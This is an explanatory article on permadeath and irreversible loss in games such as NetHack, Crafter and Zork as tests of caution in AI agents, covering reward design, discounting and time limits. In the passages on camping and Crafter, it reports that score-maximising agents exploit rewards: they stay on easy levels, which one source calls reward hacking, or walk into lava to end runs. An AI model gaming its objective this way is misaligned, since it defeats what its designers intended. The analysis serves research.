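# Permadeath and lasting resource loss in games as tests of cautious play by AI agents

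## What permanent loss in a game is, and what it is meant to test

Permadeath is a rule in some games that the death of the player's character ends the run permanently, with no saved game to return to. A run is one play of a game, from the start to death, victory or a time limit. Other games let a dead character come back but never replace some of what it spent or left behind. AI researchers use both kinds of game to train and test agents, which are programs that choose the moves, and people often treat the results as evidence about caution as well as ability. Getting one fragile character through a long dungeon suggests that an agent is cautious, but whether it is cautious is harder to establish, partly because the character can lose something permanently while the program playing it loses very little.

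In NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, the player guides a hero down through more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet and carry it back out. A typical choice might arise on the sixth level, when the hero has 8 of its 40 health points and one healing potion left, and a hostile dwarf is a few squares away. One staircase leads up to a level the hero has already cleared. Another leads down to an unexplored level, which is likely to have stronger monsters and offer more points. The hero can drink the potion, fight the dwarf, go up to rest, or risk going down with low health.

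If the hero dies in NetHack, the player cannot go back to a point before the death. The next run starts with a new hero in a new dungeon, as Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, their report on a competition for NetHack programs.

Lasting resource loss means the use or loss of something that the game will not replace within the run. Drinking a potion is a smaller loss than dying, but nothing guarantees that the dungeon holds another, so a sensible player plans as if it were the last. NetHack has many near cases of lasting loss and some strict ones. *The NetHack Learning Environment*, by Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, which turned the game into a research tool, describes a hero who wades into water and finds the writing gone from its scrolls and spellbooks. It also reproduces the game's messages from a fight in which the hero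 dies and is revived by a medallion that then crumbles to dust, so the player loses the item instead of the run.

The third way to lose is to reach an unwinnable position, where the hero is alive and play continues but victory is no longer possible. In one of the training tasks that Küttler and colleagues built, the agent must reach the stairs together with the hero's pet. If the pet dies or falls through a trap door, the agent can no longer complete the task, though the hero may be in perfect health. Unwinnable positions matter most in text adventures, where a player may not notice one for hundreds of moves.

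The permadeath rule in roguelikes goes back to *Rogue*, the dungeon game of about 1980 that gave the genre its name. Its developers at first provided no way to save, so players had to finish in one sitting. When they added saving, players reloaded the same file until they got the result they wanted. The developers wanted choices to have real consequences, so they made the program delete the save file on loading it. Nearly all of *Rogue*'s descendants, including *NetHack*, kept this rule. Players can stop and resume later, but they can't return to an earlier point and try something else. Some get around this by copying the save file by hand, which is known as save scumming.

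### Four kinds of game

Roguelikes are the strictest games in this literature. In NetHack, the player explores, fights, and collects equipment whose uses and dangers are often unknown until someone tries it. When the character dies, the player loses everything. Küttler and colleagues describe a game score that rises with the depth reached, monsters killed, gold collected, and knowledge gained about items. BALROG, a benchmark for language models that includes the *NetHack Learning Environment*, argues that points track progress poorly, since winners finish with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million. It instead uses a measure called progression, which runs from 0 at the start to 100 for winning the game, known as ascension. The measure uses records of human games to estimate how often players won after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level, and takes the higher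 of the two figures.

Survival games also require the player to meet a character's physical needs. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The character's food, water and rest run down over time, and its health starts to fall once any of them reaches zero. Zombies, skeletons and lava can also kill it. According to *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), the player restarts after a death in a new random world with an empty inventory. Most losses short of death are reversible, because the character can eat, drink and sleep to recover its health. Crafter's score combines the success rates for 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond or waking up safely after sleep, but does not include how long the character survived.

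Minecraft has no permadeath under its ordinary rules, though an optional "hardcore" mode adds it. A player who dies returns to a bed, and the items they were carrying fall to the ground and vanish unless someone collects them in time. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) set four agents to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve of the eyes that open the final portal, and a teammate picked them up two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. The team won despite dying 605 times. Researchers usually score Minecraft agents by the milestones they reach, and on that measure an agent that dies loses time and belongings.

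In the text adventure *Zork I*, the player types commands and reads what happens, trying to collect 20 treasures and score up to 350 points. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* describes how several language models fared at it. A player who dies appears to lose 10 points but can carry on. gpt-5.4-pro died once, played almost to the end, and then could not finish, apparently because the missing points kept it from getting the last item it needed. Leaving an object in the wrong place can do as much harm. gpt-4o-mini put down its lantern just before going through a one-way trap door, and waited on the far side for the rest of the run.

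| Game | What death costs | What else is lost for good | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | The whole run | Used potions and scrolls, if no others turn up; dead pets | In-game points; progression for language models |
| Crafter | The whole run | Very little | Success rates on 22 achievements, combined in one figure |
| Minecraft (ordinary rules) | A trip back to the bed, and the belongings carried | Dropped items that burn or that nobody collects in time | Milestones, such as a diamond or the dragon |
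| *Zork I* | 10 points, and possibly the ending | Objects on the wrong side of a one-way passage | Points out of 350 |

### How an agent comes to play

Two types of agent play these games. The older type uses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. The designers decide what earns reward. In Crafter, Hafner gives 1 point the first time the character completes each achievement in a run, takes away 0.1 for each health point lost, and gives 0.1 for each one regained. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation. During training, the agent plays the game an enormous number of times, and its policy shifts towards actions that tended to be followed by more reward.

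Reinforcement learning researchers call a run an episode, though *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) also uses the word "lives" for its Crafter agent. Like many agents, this one learned a value function alongside its policy. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. The reward an agent can still expect if it stays alive is its continuation value, which it loses when it dies. Designers can add a death penalty, a negative reward for dying, but Hafner left one out of Crafter, reasoning that losing health points already lowers the agent's reward.

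The newer kind of agent is the language-model player, a language model that chooses the game's actions, usually without any training on that game. It needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its actions and stores its notes. The BALROG harness turns the NetHack screen into sentences about the surroundings and the inventory, and accepts commands such as "north" or "apply". *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a persistent survival world, treats the model and the harness as one agent. This is sensible, because a model that cannot see its health points will look careless however well it reasons. The model may also write its own harness. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which won NetHack in September 2026, had written all the software that connected it to the game.

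A language-model player typically receives no reward while it plays. Its instructions set the goal, and the rest of its attitude to danger has to come from earlier training, including anything people have written about the game. When it takes a risk, there may be no numerical value assigned to its character's life.

### Skill, prudence and risk aversion

The people who built these tests were mostly interested in things other than caution. Küttler and colleagues wanted a testbed for exploration, planning, learning skills and using language. Meta AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020) emphasises robustness and the ability to handle unfamiliar levels. Hafner comes closer by listing survival among Crafter's challenges, but objects that players in earlier environments could often survive by doing nothing. Cornelisse's *Lessons from reaching level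 6 in Craftax* (2026), an account of training an agent on an extended version of Crafter, describes games as microcosms that isolate some real-world difficulties and make them measurable.

Permadeath is relevant here mainly as a source of difficulty. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) names it first among the things that make the game hard for people, ahead of the scarcity of information and the intolerance of error. A long run under permadeath requires that the agent did not die, but it can reflect at least three different things about the agent. The hero with 8 health points can illustrate each.

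Skill is handling danger well. A skilful player throws daggers at a dwarf while it is still out of reach, then fights from a staircase to keep an escape route open. Such a player survives the same dangers more often than a less skilful one. Knowledge alone does not count as skill. Kenny points out that a language model can explain a monster well and then fail to use the explanation when the monster arrives.

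Prudence means accepting danger only when the likely gain justifies the possible loss. A prudent player goes down to the lower level without hesitation with 40 health points, but stays out of it with 8.

Risk aversion is a preference for a surer result over a gamble with an equal or somewhat higher average result. Suppose that climbing the stairs to rest reliably earns the hero 900 more points by the end of the run, while going down at once brings 2,000 more points half the time and death with no more points the other half. The gamble averages 1,000 points. A player who cares only about the average goes down, which is prudent by the definition above because the likely gain justifies the danger. A risk-averse player goes up, giving up 100 points on average to avoid the variance, or the spread between the good outcome and the bad one.

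If the lower level is worth 1,600 points instead of 2,000, the gamble averages 800 points and both players retreat up the stairs, so an observer can't tell them apart by that move. A fighter skilled enough to survive the descent three times in four would average 1,200 points from the same gamble, and would be right to go down where a weaker player should not. A choice that looks reckless may therefore reflect an accurate estimate of the player's own strength.

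Researchers can test risk aversion more directly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes tests in which a language model chooses between gambles, with each option's possible gains and losses stated in dollars. In NetHack, players have to estimate the odds themselves, and one who badly underestimates how dangerous a dwarf is will behave much like one who enjoys taking risks.

### Permanent for the character, not for the learner

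A more basic difficulty with reading caution into these results is that death is permanent only for the hero. The agent controlling the hero learned to play by losing many thousands of heroes, usually far more, and starting again after each death. Küttler and colleagues report that 863,918,816 simulated heroes had died in their project by the time they wrote their paper. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program for the card game *Slay the Spire*, where defeat also ends the run. The program played about 13.8 million games before a test in which it won 90 out of 100.

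The study by Naderi and colleagues allows a rough count for Crafter. They tested their agent after 10 billion steps of training. In 10,000 test runs it lasted about 944 steps on average, and only five runs reached the time limit, which leaves death as the end of nearly all the others. At that length, 10 billion steps come to something like ten million lives. (The true number is probably higher, since a beginner tends to die sooner.)

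When an agent trained over many runs dies, its total reward for that run falls, training adjusts its policy slightly, and it starts again in a new world. It learns that lava kills by walking into lava. It may well end up playing carefully, because careful play raises its average reward, but it has never faced a mistake it couldn't recover from. A person or machine facing a real irreversible loss cannot learn to avoid it by trial and error.

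Küttler and colleagues forbid save scumming during testing, so each run they measure is a single life, but they place no restrictions on training. An agent's score on unseen dungeons therefore shows how it behaves with one life after practising with as many lives as the available computing power allowed.

Most language-model players know a game's dangers largely from other people's accounts, not from dying in it millions of times. They may still get another try after a run ends. GPT-6 Astra came close to winning NetHack on its first try, by Kenny's account, and won on its third. A harness that keeps notes can also pass on what one character's death taught to the next run.

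## How rewards and discounting set the price of dying

An agent that maximises its average reward has a reason to avoid death even if its designers never punish it for dying, because a dead agent collects no more reward. The more reward lies ahead, the more the agent loses by dying and the less risk it should accept. Designers can also change the size of this loss without meaning to, for example when they choose how heavily to discount future reward or when to stop a run.

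### The break-even risk

Suppose an agent can play safe and expect to collect V, its continuation value, over the rest of the run. It can also take a gamble that kills it with probability p. If it survives the gamble, it gets an extra gain g and still has V ahead of it. If it dies, it pays a death penalty L, which is zero when the designers haven't set one. On average the gamble brings

(1 − p)(g + V) − pL

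while playing safe brings V. The gamble is the better choice when

p < g / (g + V + L)

Suppose an agent expects 10 more points from the rest of its run and can risk death to gain 1 extra point if it survives. With no death penalty, it should accept a risk of death up to 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. A death penalty of 10 points lowers the limit to 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If the agent expects no more points from the run and faces no death penalty, it should accept any risk short of certain death for even the smallest gain.

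The same formula applies to the wounded NetHack hero. Climbing the stairs to rest was worth 900 points, while going down gave even odds of 2,000 points or death. V is therefore 900 and g is 1,100, so the hero should accept a risk of death of up to 55%, and the 50% risk of going down is just within that limit. If surviving the descent is worth only 1,600 points, g falls to 700 and the limit to about 44%, so the hero should climb.

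This version assumes that the hero must survive to collect the gain. If the hero collects it before facing the danger, the limit becomes g / (V + L), which is 10% instead of 9.1% in the first example.

V alone deters an agent from dying, but only once the agent has learned V. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) therefore gives a reason to add a death penalty early in training. In its example, moving left ends the game and moving right continues it, but both moves earn zero immediately. The agent would eventually learn that moving right leads to later rewards, but its early estimates are too poor to show the difference. An immediate penalty for losing shows it at once. However, the penalty also changes the agent's goal. With L at 10, the agent will keep refusing risks between 4.8% and 9.1% that would have raised its average score.

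The formula also accounts only for the life in progress. An agent can learn to guard each life closely, but the formula leaves out the lives it lost while learning V and p. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about Atari games, where an agent that can always play again has no strong incentive to explore carefully.

### Discounting and the horizon

Most reinforcement learning programs give a reward less weight the later it comes. They multiply it by a discount factor, written γ and set slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the total that the agent maximises as

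G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. Discounting keeps this total finite even if a run could go on forever.

Small changes in the discount factor γ have a large effect over long delays. A reward 1,000 steps ahead keeps about 0.00004 of its value when γ is 0.99 and about 0.37 when γ is 0.999, more than 8,000 times as much.

For example, an agent that earns 0.01 points per step while alive and faces no death penalty has a continuation value of 0.01 / (1 − γ). The formula then gives the highest risk of death the agent should accept for 1 extra point.

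| Discount factor | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps ahead | Continuation value | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 0.9995 | 0.61 | 20 | 4.8% |

The game and its rewards are the same in every row. The first agent would look reckless next to the third only because it gives less weight to future rewards. Raising the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.9995 makes the agent exactly as careful as the death penalty of 10 did.

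Designers can't simply raise the factor until a whole game counts. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, trained simple NetHack agents for 8 billion steps each at different discount factors, with a reward for revealing new parts of the dungeon map. The agents collected more reward with each increase up to 0.9995. Above that, performance collapsed, probably because the totals became too variable for the program to estimate. (More reward here means more map uncovered. A longer-lived agent would tend to manage that, but so would a faster one.)

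According to figures that Matthews and colleagues cite, human wins in NetHack take between 10,000 and 100,000 turns on average. Even with a discount factor of 0.9995, a reward 37,000 steps away counts for about a hundred-millionth of its value. The prospect of winning therefore adds almost nothing to V for an agent on the first dungeon level. If the agent is careful there, it is protecting rewards it expects within the next few thousand steps.

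Discounting applies to each step an agent takes, and a step in NetHack doesn't always match one game turn. Matthews and colleagues let their agents use NetHack's full set of commands, and the agents learned to press three keys that make the hero wait and heal for 99 turns. Browsing a menu uses up steps while no time passes in the dungeon. At a discount factor of 0.999, resting through three key presses lowers the value of everything that follows by about 0.3%, while pressing a key for each of the 99 turns would lower it by about 9%. The choice of commands therefore changes how much discounting penalizes the same cautious act.

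### Small risks over a long game

The hazard is the probability of dying in the next turn, given survival so far. If the hazard stays at h, the chance of surviving n turns is (1 − h)ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns, according to Kenny. To have an even chance of surviving 37,000 turns, a player must keep the average hazard below about 1 in 53,000 per turn. A hazard of 1 in 10,000 would leave only a 2.5% chance of lasting that long.

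Hazard in a real game varies, from close to zero in an empty corridor to much higher in a fight. Survival depends roughly on the sum of the hazard over the whole game, which has to stay below about 0.69 for at least an even chance. A few bold decisions can bring the sum close to that limit. A player who accepts seven gambles, each with a 9.1% risk of death, has a 51% chance of surviving them all, even if the rest of the game is safe.

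*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines the same problem in Pommerman, a game in which players clear paths and attack each other with bombs that can also kill whoever placed them. If each bomb kills its owner with probability x, the chance of dying while using k bombs is 1 − (1 − x)^k. For eight bombs, that is 98% when x is 0.4 and about 75% when x is 0.16, the best case in the study. The agent needs bombs to play well, so it can't avoid the danger altogether, and it gets no reward for surviving them until all its opponents are dead.

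Background hazard also reduces how much a player has to lose. In the table, the agent with a discount factor of 0.999 had a continuation value of 10, assuming it never died by accident. With a background hazard of 1 in 1,000 per step, its continuation value falls to about 5, because it will probably die before collecting the rest. The risk it should accept for 1 extra point rises from 9.1% to about 17%. A clumsy player should therefore take bigger gambles than an expert with the same goals, and an observer could easily mistake this for a difference in temperament.

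All of this requires a fair estimate of the danger, which is hard to get from a single life. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. They proved that the longer AIXI survives, the safer it believes its surroundings are, and that its estimate of the chance of dying on its current path tends to zero whatever the true chance is. Agents trained on games have better information, because their training data includes their deaths.

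### Time limits and deaths

A step limit ends the run even if the character is healthy. As the limit approaches, there is less reward left to collect, so V shrinks, the acceptable risk rises, and reckless play becomes rational.

Pardo and colleagues built a small driving game to show this. A car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit, and earns 1 point only if it gets there before time runs out. On each move the driver can stay in the queue, which advances the car one place half the time, or overtake, which advances it 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. (I take the remaining 10% as standing still.)

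With one move left and one place to go, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%, so the driver should overtake. With two moves left, the best plan is more cautious: wait first, and overtake only if the car has not moved. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking on both moves.

An agent can adjust in this way only if it knows how much time remains. When Pardo and colleagues let the agent observe the remaining time, it learned to switch between the two actions at the right moments. Without that information, agents settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves that varied with the random starting point of their training. In another test, an agent controlling a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop steadily and then throw itself forward just before the limit, gaining distance when it had nothing left to lose by falling.

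Tests of language models also limit the length of a run. *PRO-LONG* (2026), a study of memory in language-model players, allows 20,000 actions per NetHack run, although a successful run often requires tens of thousands. A player with 50 actions left and no prospect of winning has little reason to save its last healing potion or keep its character alive.

When a time limit is only a convenience for training and the designers want an agent that could carry on indefinitely, the training code has to treat reaching the limit differently from dying. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a software library for reinforcement learning, uses "termination" for an ending that depends on the state of the game and "truncation" for one that comes from running out of time.

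The difference between a death and a time limit matters because many training methods update the value of a state by adding the reward just received to the discounted value of the next state. The code should set that next value to zero after a death, because there is no more reward to collect, but use its estimate of the value after a time limit, because the character could have kept collecting reward.

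If the code treats time limits as deaths, the agent learns that healthy characters often earn no further rewards. Suppose this error halves its estimate of V from 10 to 5. The agent will then accept a risk of death of about 17% for 1 extra point, instead of 9.1%. The opposite mistake, treating deaths as time limits, credits a dead character with rewards it will never collect and can remove most of the agent's incentive to keep the character alive.

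Towers and colleagues illustrate the choice with a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line counts as a termination, the agent has no reason to avoid crashing just after it. If it counts as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race will continue, which is somewhat slower but safer. Pardo and colleagues got the same effect with the hopping robot. Using the correct update, they trained it in runs of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

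*Syllabus* (2024) explains that the NetHack Challenge environment also stops a run when the game clock has not moved for 150 steps, usually because the agent is stuck in a menu or taking meaningless actions. This ending is harder to classify because the hero is alive and the run has not reached its time limit. Treating it as a truncation would credit the agent with future rewards it was doing nothing to earn, so a designer who wants to discourage getting stuck has good reason to treat it as a death.

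### When an early death pays

Designers often penalize agents slightly for each step to discourage dawdling. If these penalties outweigh the rewards still to come, V is negative, and dying is better than continuing. At a discount factor of 0.999, a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 points over an endless run. An agent that expects less than 10 points of other discounted reward would do better to die at once. A separate penalty for dying prevents this if it is larger than the loss the agent expects from staying alive.

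Martin and colleagues proved that, for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works, the sign of the rewards can determine whether it avoids or seeks death. They represent death as a state that the agent can never leave and where its reward is always zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it, provided it has an alternative worth taking. If the same rewards are shifted down until all of them are negative, the agent seeks certain death whenever it can, because zero is then the best result available. Subtracting a constant from every reward would not change which behaviour is best in an endless task without death, but it can when death is possible, because the constant is subtracted only while the agent is alive.

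The step penalty in the *NetHack Learning Environment* is much milder. Küttler and colleagues deduct 0.001 for an action that does not advance the game clock, such as walking into a wall. At a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that repeated such actions forever would lose a discounted total of 1 point, while finding the staircase in one of their tasks earns 100. The agent can also avoid the penalty by letting a turn pass, so it has hardly any reason to die to escape it.

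The same problem can arise without a penalty for each step. In Crafter, Naderi and colleagues found that their agent usually ended its runs by walking into lava once little reward remained, and that a death penalty of 2 points stopped this behavior.

Rewards that keep coming have the opposite effect. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained two expert agents on a fast version of Crafter, one for survival and one for gathering, each with its own reward. The agents' recorded runs averaged 7,887 steps, against about 944 for the agent that Naderi and colleagues tested on the same version. About half the recorded actions did nothing, though some of this was sensible waiting, such as sheltering from monsters. The agents in the two studies also differed in design, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

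If death does not end the run, V in the formula should be replaced by the value of what the player loses by dying. Under Minecraft's ordinary rules, that may be only a few belongings and the time to walk back. A player who is far from home and carrying nothing may even gain by dying, since respawning can save the trip.

### Caution without risk aversion

All of this caution comes from maximizing the average score, without any risk aversion. An agent with 10 points still ahead of it refuses a 10% risk of death for 1 extra point if it survives, because refusing gives the higher average. It would accept the same gamble at a 9% risk, however widely the results might vary. A retreat or a saved potion therefore does not show that an agent dislikes risk.

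A risk-averse objective would also account for the spread of results. One simple version maximises the average square root of the points. For the wounded hero, a certain 900 points then counts as 30, while an even chance of 2,000 points or nothing counts as about 22, so the hero climbs the stairs even though going down has the higher average. Other versions subtract an amount for variance, or maximise the average of the worst tenth of runs. An observer could not tell from the climb alone which objective the agent had, because an agent that maximised only its average score would also climb if the penalty for dying were more than 200 points.

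### Players without a reward

*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) introduced NetPlay, an early language-model player with no training on the game. Such a player has no learned V and usually no L, so its instructions and what it has read have to determine how much weight it gives to dying.

Instructions can change how much an agent loses by dying, even if they never mention death. If the goal is to win NetHack, a hero who dies on the tenth level has achieved nothing, so almost any avoidable risk is a bad one. If the goal is to get as deep as possible, the same hero keeps credit for ten levels and loses only the chance of going deeper. Progression works the second way, since it measures how far a run got and deducts nothing for dying.

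The way researchers combine scores from several runs can further reduce the penalty for dying. *PRO-LONG* reports a player's best score over a series of NetHack runs. Suppose the wounded hero's choice comes up in two runs, in the version where going down brings 1,600 points or nothing. The gamble averages 800 points, less than the 900 for climbing. But going down in one run and climbing in the other gives a best score of 1,600 half the time and 900 otherwise. That averages 1,250, compared with 900 for climbing twice and 1,200 for going down twice, so a player trying to maximize this measure should gamble in one of the two runs.

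The model's training text may instead make it more cautious. *PRO-LONG* describes NetHack as a game whose conventions an agent is likely to know, and much of the writing about such games is advice on staying alive from players who have lost hours of progress to one mistake. A model may learn these players' habits along with facts about the game. It might then refuse a gamble because players usually advise against it, without estimating what the hero could gain or lose.

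## NetHack agents trained or built to score points

Before researchers tested language models on NetHack, they mostly judged agents by the game's own score. Some agents learned by reinforcement learning, with each rise in the score as their reward, and others followed hand-written rules. Since GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026, these agents' results no longer show what AI can do in NetHack. They still show how a reward for points affects an agent's willingness to face danger, because many of the high scorers stayed near the top of the dungeon.

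### The first trained agents

The *NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) gives an agent roughly what a human player sees: a map of symbols (79 columns by 21 rows), the hero's health and other statistics, the latest message and the inventory. The agent chooses from 93 commands. Küttler and colleagues defined seven tasks with different rewards. The score task rewards the increase in the game's score since the last step, and the scout task gives 1 point for each map tile the agent uncovers. The other five involve finding a staircase (with or without the pet), eating, collecting gold, and finding a character called the Oracle.

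The agents trained for a billion steps on each task, with four types of hero. On the score task, the monk averaged 748 points and reached dungeon level 5.4, while the tourist, a much weaker hero, averaged 11 points and rarely left the first level.

Küttler and colleagues also tracked what killed the heroes during training. Starvation and traps became less common causes of death. Their explanation is that the agents had learned to fight and go downstairs, so they probably died in combat before hunger or a trap could kill them. The decline therefore may not mean that the agents became more careful. Agents on the score and scout tasks soon learned not to eat rotten corpses, but food poisoning became prominent again towards the end of training.

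These agents had few ways to be careful. In the main experiments they could move, search, kick and eat, but they couldn't drink a healing potion or pray, which is a common emergency remedy in NetHack. A badly wounded hero could do little except walk away, so its death is weak evidence that the agent was reckless. The agents did learn to risk injury for the sake of progress by kicking down locked doors. Kicking a wall by mistake hurts the hero, and one of the wizard's five best runs ended that way.

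### The 2021 competition

The NetHack Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, compared hand-written programs with trained ones. Hambro and colleagues, who organised it, varied the type of hero between runs and let programs use the full keyboard. They ranked entries by number of wins, then median score, then mean score. In the final phase, each team could submit three versions of its program, and each version was tested on 4,096 runs.

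No entry came close to winning the game. AutoAscend, a hand-written program by Michał and Maciej Sypetkowski, took first place with a median of 5,300 points. This was nearly three times the median of the best neural entry, RAPH, which implies that RAPH's median was around 1,800. RAPH learned to fight by reinforcement learning but used hand-written rules for eating, exploration and equipment.

The organisers gave several reasons for the gap. Programmers could write whole strategies into their code, such as finding a particular town, and use their knowledge of the game to decide when each applied. They could also have the program store facts that would matter much later. Trained agents had to learn such strategies from rare rewards, and there was no established way to give them the advice that human players read on the NetHack wiki.

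The ranking favoured steady play because it used the median score. A program that scored 5,000 points in every run would beat one that scored 3,000 in 60% of its runs and 50,000 in the rest, even though the second program would average 21,800. Teams responded by concentrating on their weakest heroes. Some programs ended a run once it had reached a certain score, to save testing time, and some deliberately kept the hero on the top levels.

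### AutoAscend's safety rules

AutoAscend uses strategies that can interrupt one another. If a monster appears while the hero is exploring, the combat strategy takes over. If the hero gets into serious trouble during the fight, the emergency healing strategy takes over, which can use potions, basic spells or prayer.

In combat, the agent scores 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. The hero can step, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that frightens off many monsters. The hero retreats when a step away from the monster scores higher than any attack. Separate rules stop the hero from hitting certain monsters at close range, such as the floating eye, which can paralyse its attacker.

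AutoAscend also keeps its hero on the first dungeon levels until it reaches experience level 8. A hero gains experience levels mainly by killing monsters, and each one makes it stronger, so the hero is better able to handle the danger when it goes deeper.

The program manages food with three rules:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the floor until the hero is full.
2. If there are none, eat stored food rations once the hero is hungry.
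3. As a last resort, pray when the hero starts fainting from hunger, but never within 500 turns of the previous prayer.

Under these rules, the program eats corpses first, because they soon rot, and saves its rations, which last. Prayer is also a limited resource, because a hero who prays too often angers their god.

AutoAscend used prayer sparingly, but waiting so long to pray put its hero at great risk. According to Hambro and colleagues, the hero fainted in 93% of runs and died while unconscious from hunger in about 32%. An angry god killed it in another 204 of at most 12,288 runs.

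### Why a score-maximiser stays upstairs

Camping means staying in an easy part of the game to collect points. In NetHack, killing monsters raises the score, and new monsters keep appearing on every level, including the easiest. Going deeper also raises the score, but the monsters there are more dangerous, and an agent that dies earns no more points. An agent that can reliably kill weak monsters may therefore score more on average by staying on an easy level.

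An agent that maximises its score can have a strong incentive to stay on an easy level. Suppose, hypothetically, that the hero has a 2% chance of dying there in every 1,000 turns and earns 100 points each time it survives them. If it stays until it dies, it will earn 4,900 points on average. On a deeper level, it earns 300 points per 1,000 turns survived, but the risk of death is 10%, so it will earn 2,700 points on average, plus perhaps 50 for reaching the new level. The agent would therefore stay on the easy level, even though the deeper one yields points three times as fast. The deeper level would have to yield about 540 points per 1,000 turns to make the move worthwhile.

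This leaves out the chance of winning. Winning human runs averaged 6.98 million points in a sample that Hambro and colleagues took from a public server. At that score, a chance of winning of just 1 in 3,200 would make going down the better choice on average.

A trained agent is unlikely to play for the rare chance of winning, since it has probably never won during training and discounting leaves such a distant reward with very little value. Rare wins also have almost no effect on the median score. The competition ranked entries by wins before median score, so one lucky win in thousands of runs could have earned first place, but the programs were too far from winning for this to matter.

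### Prudence or a fault in the score?

Many researchers treat camping as a fault in the score, which rewarded agents for something the designers didn't want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, classes camping as reward hacking, which means earning reward effectively but in a way the designers didn't intend. It also calls camping an instance of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

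Staying near the top of the dungeon can still reasonably be called prudent. If points are the goal, the agent is avoiding a danger that the likely gain doesn't justify. A weak hero on a deep level will probably die quickly, and Hambro and colleagues acknowledge that staying near the top protects such heroes from dangerous monsters.

A player can even win by building up strength in one place. BotHack, a hand-written program, won NetHack in 2015 partly by pudding farming. Black puddings split in two when hit with an iron weapon, so a careful player can breed and kill them almost indefinitely. Küttler and colleagues explain that BotHack did this to gain experience levels and items, which made the late fights considerably easier. *Exploration in NetHack With Secret Discovery* (2017) still listed it as the only program to have completed the game. NetHack's developers have since disabled pudding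 farming. Another bot, SWAGGINZZZ, relied on manipulating the game's random numbers, which no longer works either.

A camper stays on the upper levels however strong it becomes, and so gives up any chance of winning. BotHack looked much like one while it was farming, but it eventually used its strength to advance. Under AutoAscend's rule about experience level 8, the hero also leaves at a set point.

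Camping is not especially safe, either. A hero that doesn't explore can run out of food, which the organisers think probably contributed to the many deaths from hunger in the competition. Killing monsters also raises the hero's experience level, which makes the game generate stronger monsters. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) points out that human players commonly kill as little as possible to keep later monsters weaker.

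It is also unclear whether the agents or their programmers were responsible for the caution. *AI Finds A Way* describes camping as a behavior many agents learned, but Hambro and colleagues describe some of it as an intentional restriction. Their data suggest that RAPH was among the entries confined to the first level. RAPH's exploration rules were hand-written, so its programmers probably decided that it should stay there.

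Camping is therefore a sensible way to score points, though it defeats the aim of winning, and it is poor evidence that an agent generally avoids danger. The same training method can produce very bold play when boldness earns more. *AI Finds A Way* also covers Diplodocus, a program Meta AI trained to play the board game *Diplomacy*. It favoured all-or-nothing openings that worked well on average, although an expert player found them uncomfortably risky.

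### A reward for new ground

An ICLR Blogposts article argues that an agent maximising the score would never finish the game, because there is no limit to the points it could collect. It proposes replacing the score with the scout reward from 2020, which counts newly seen tiles. An agent can uncover each tile only once, so it must leave a fully explored level to earn more reward. The number of tiles is finite, so a fixed bonus for winning could make victory the best outcome for an agent capable of reaching it.

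The article's evidence for the new reward is weaker than its argument. It reports, from watching the agents play, that those rewarded for uncovering new tiles reached significantly deeper levels and didn't linger near the start. Its measured result is for a separate set of changes, which let the agent read menus, see its whole inventory, select items directly and know what type of hero it is playing. Together, these changes modestly increased the number of tiles uncovered. They also matter for caution, since an agent that can't read its inventory has no good way to find a healing potion.

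Rewarding an agent for uncovering new tiles still gives it a reason to stay safe, because death ends its chance to uncover more. Resting before going downstairs can therefore be worthwhile, but the agent is no longer rewarded for staying upstairs permanently.

The timing of the reward also encourages some risks. Stepping into a lit room uncovers many tiles at once, before any monster can reach the hero. If the agent uncovers 40 tiles on entering and would expect 200 more by surviving, it should accept a risk of death of up to 20% (40 divided by 200). A badly wounded hero might expect only 50 more tiles, which raises the limit to 80%. The agent should then often run for the next staircase and uncover as many tiles as it can before it dies.

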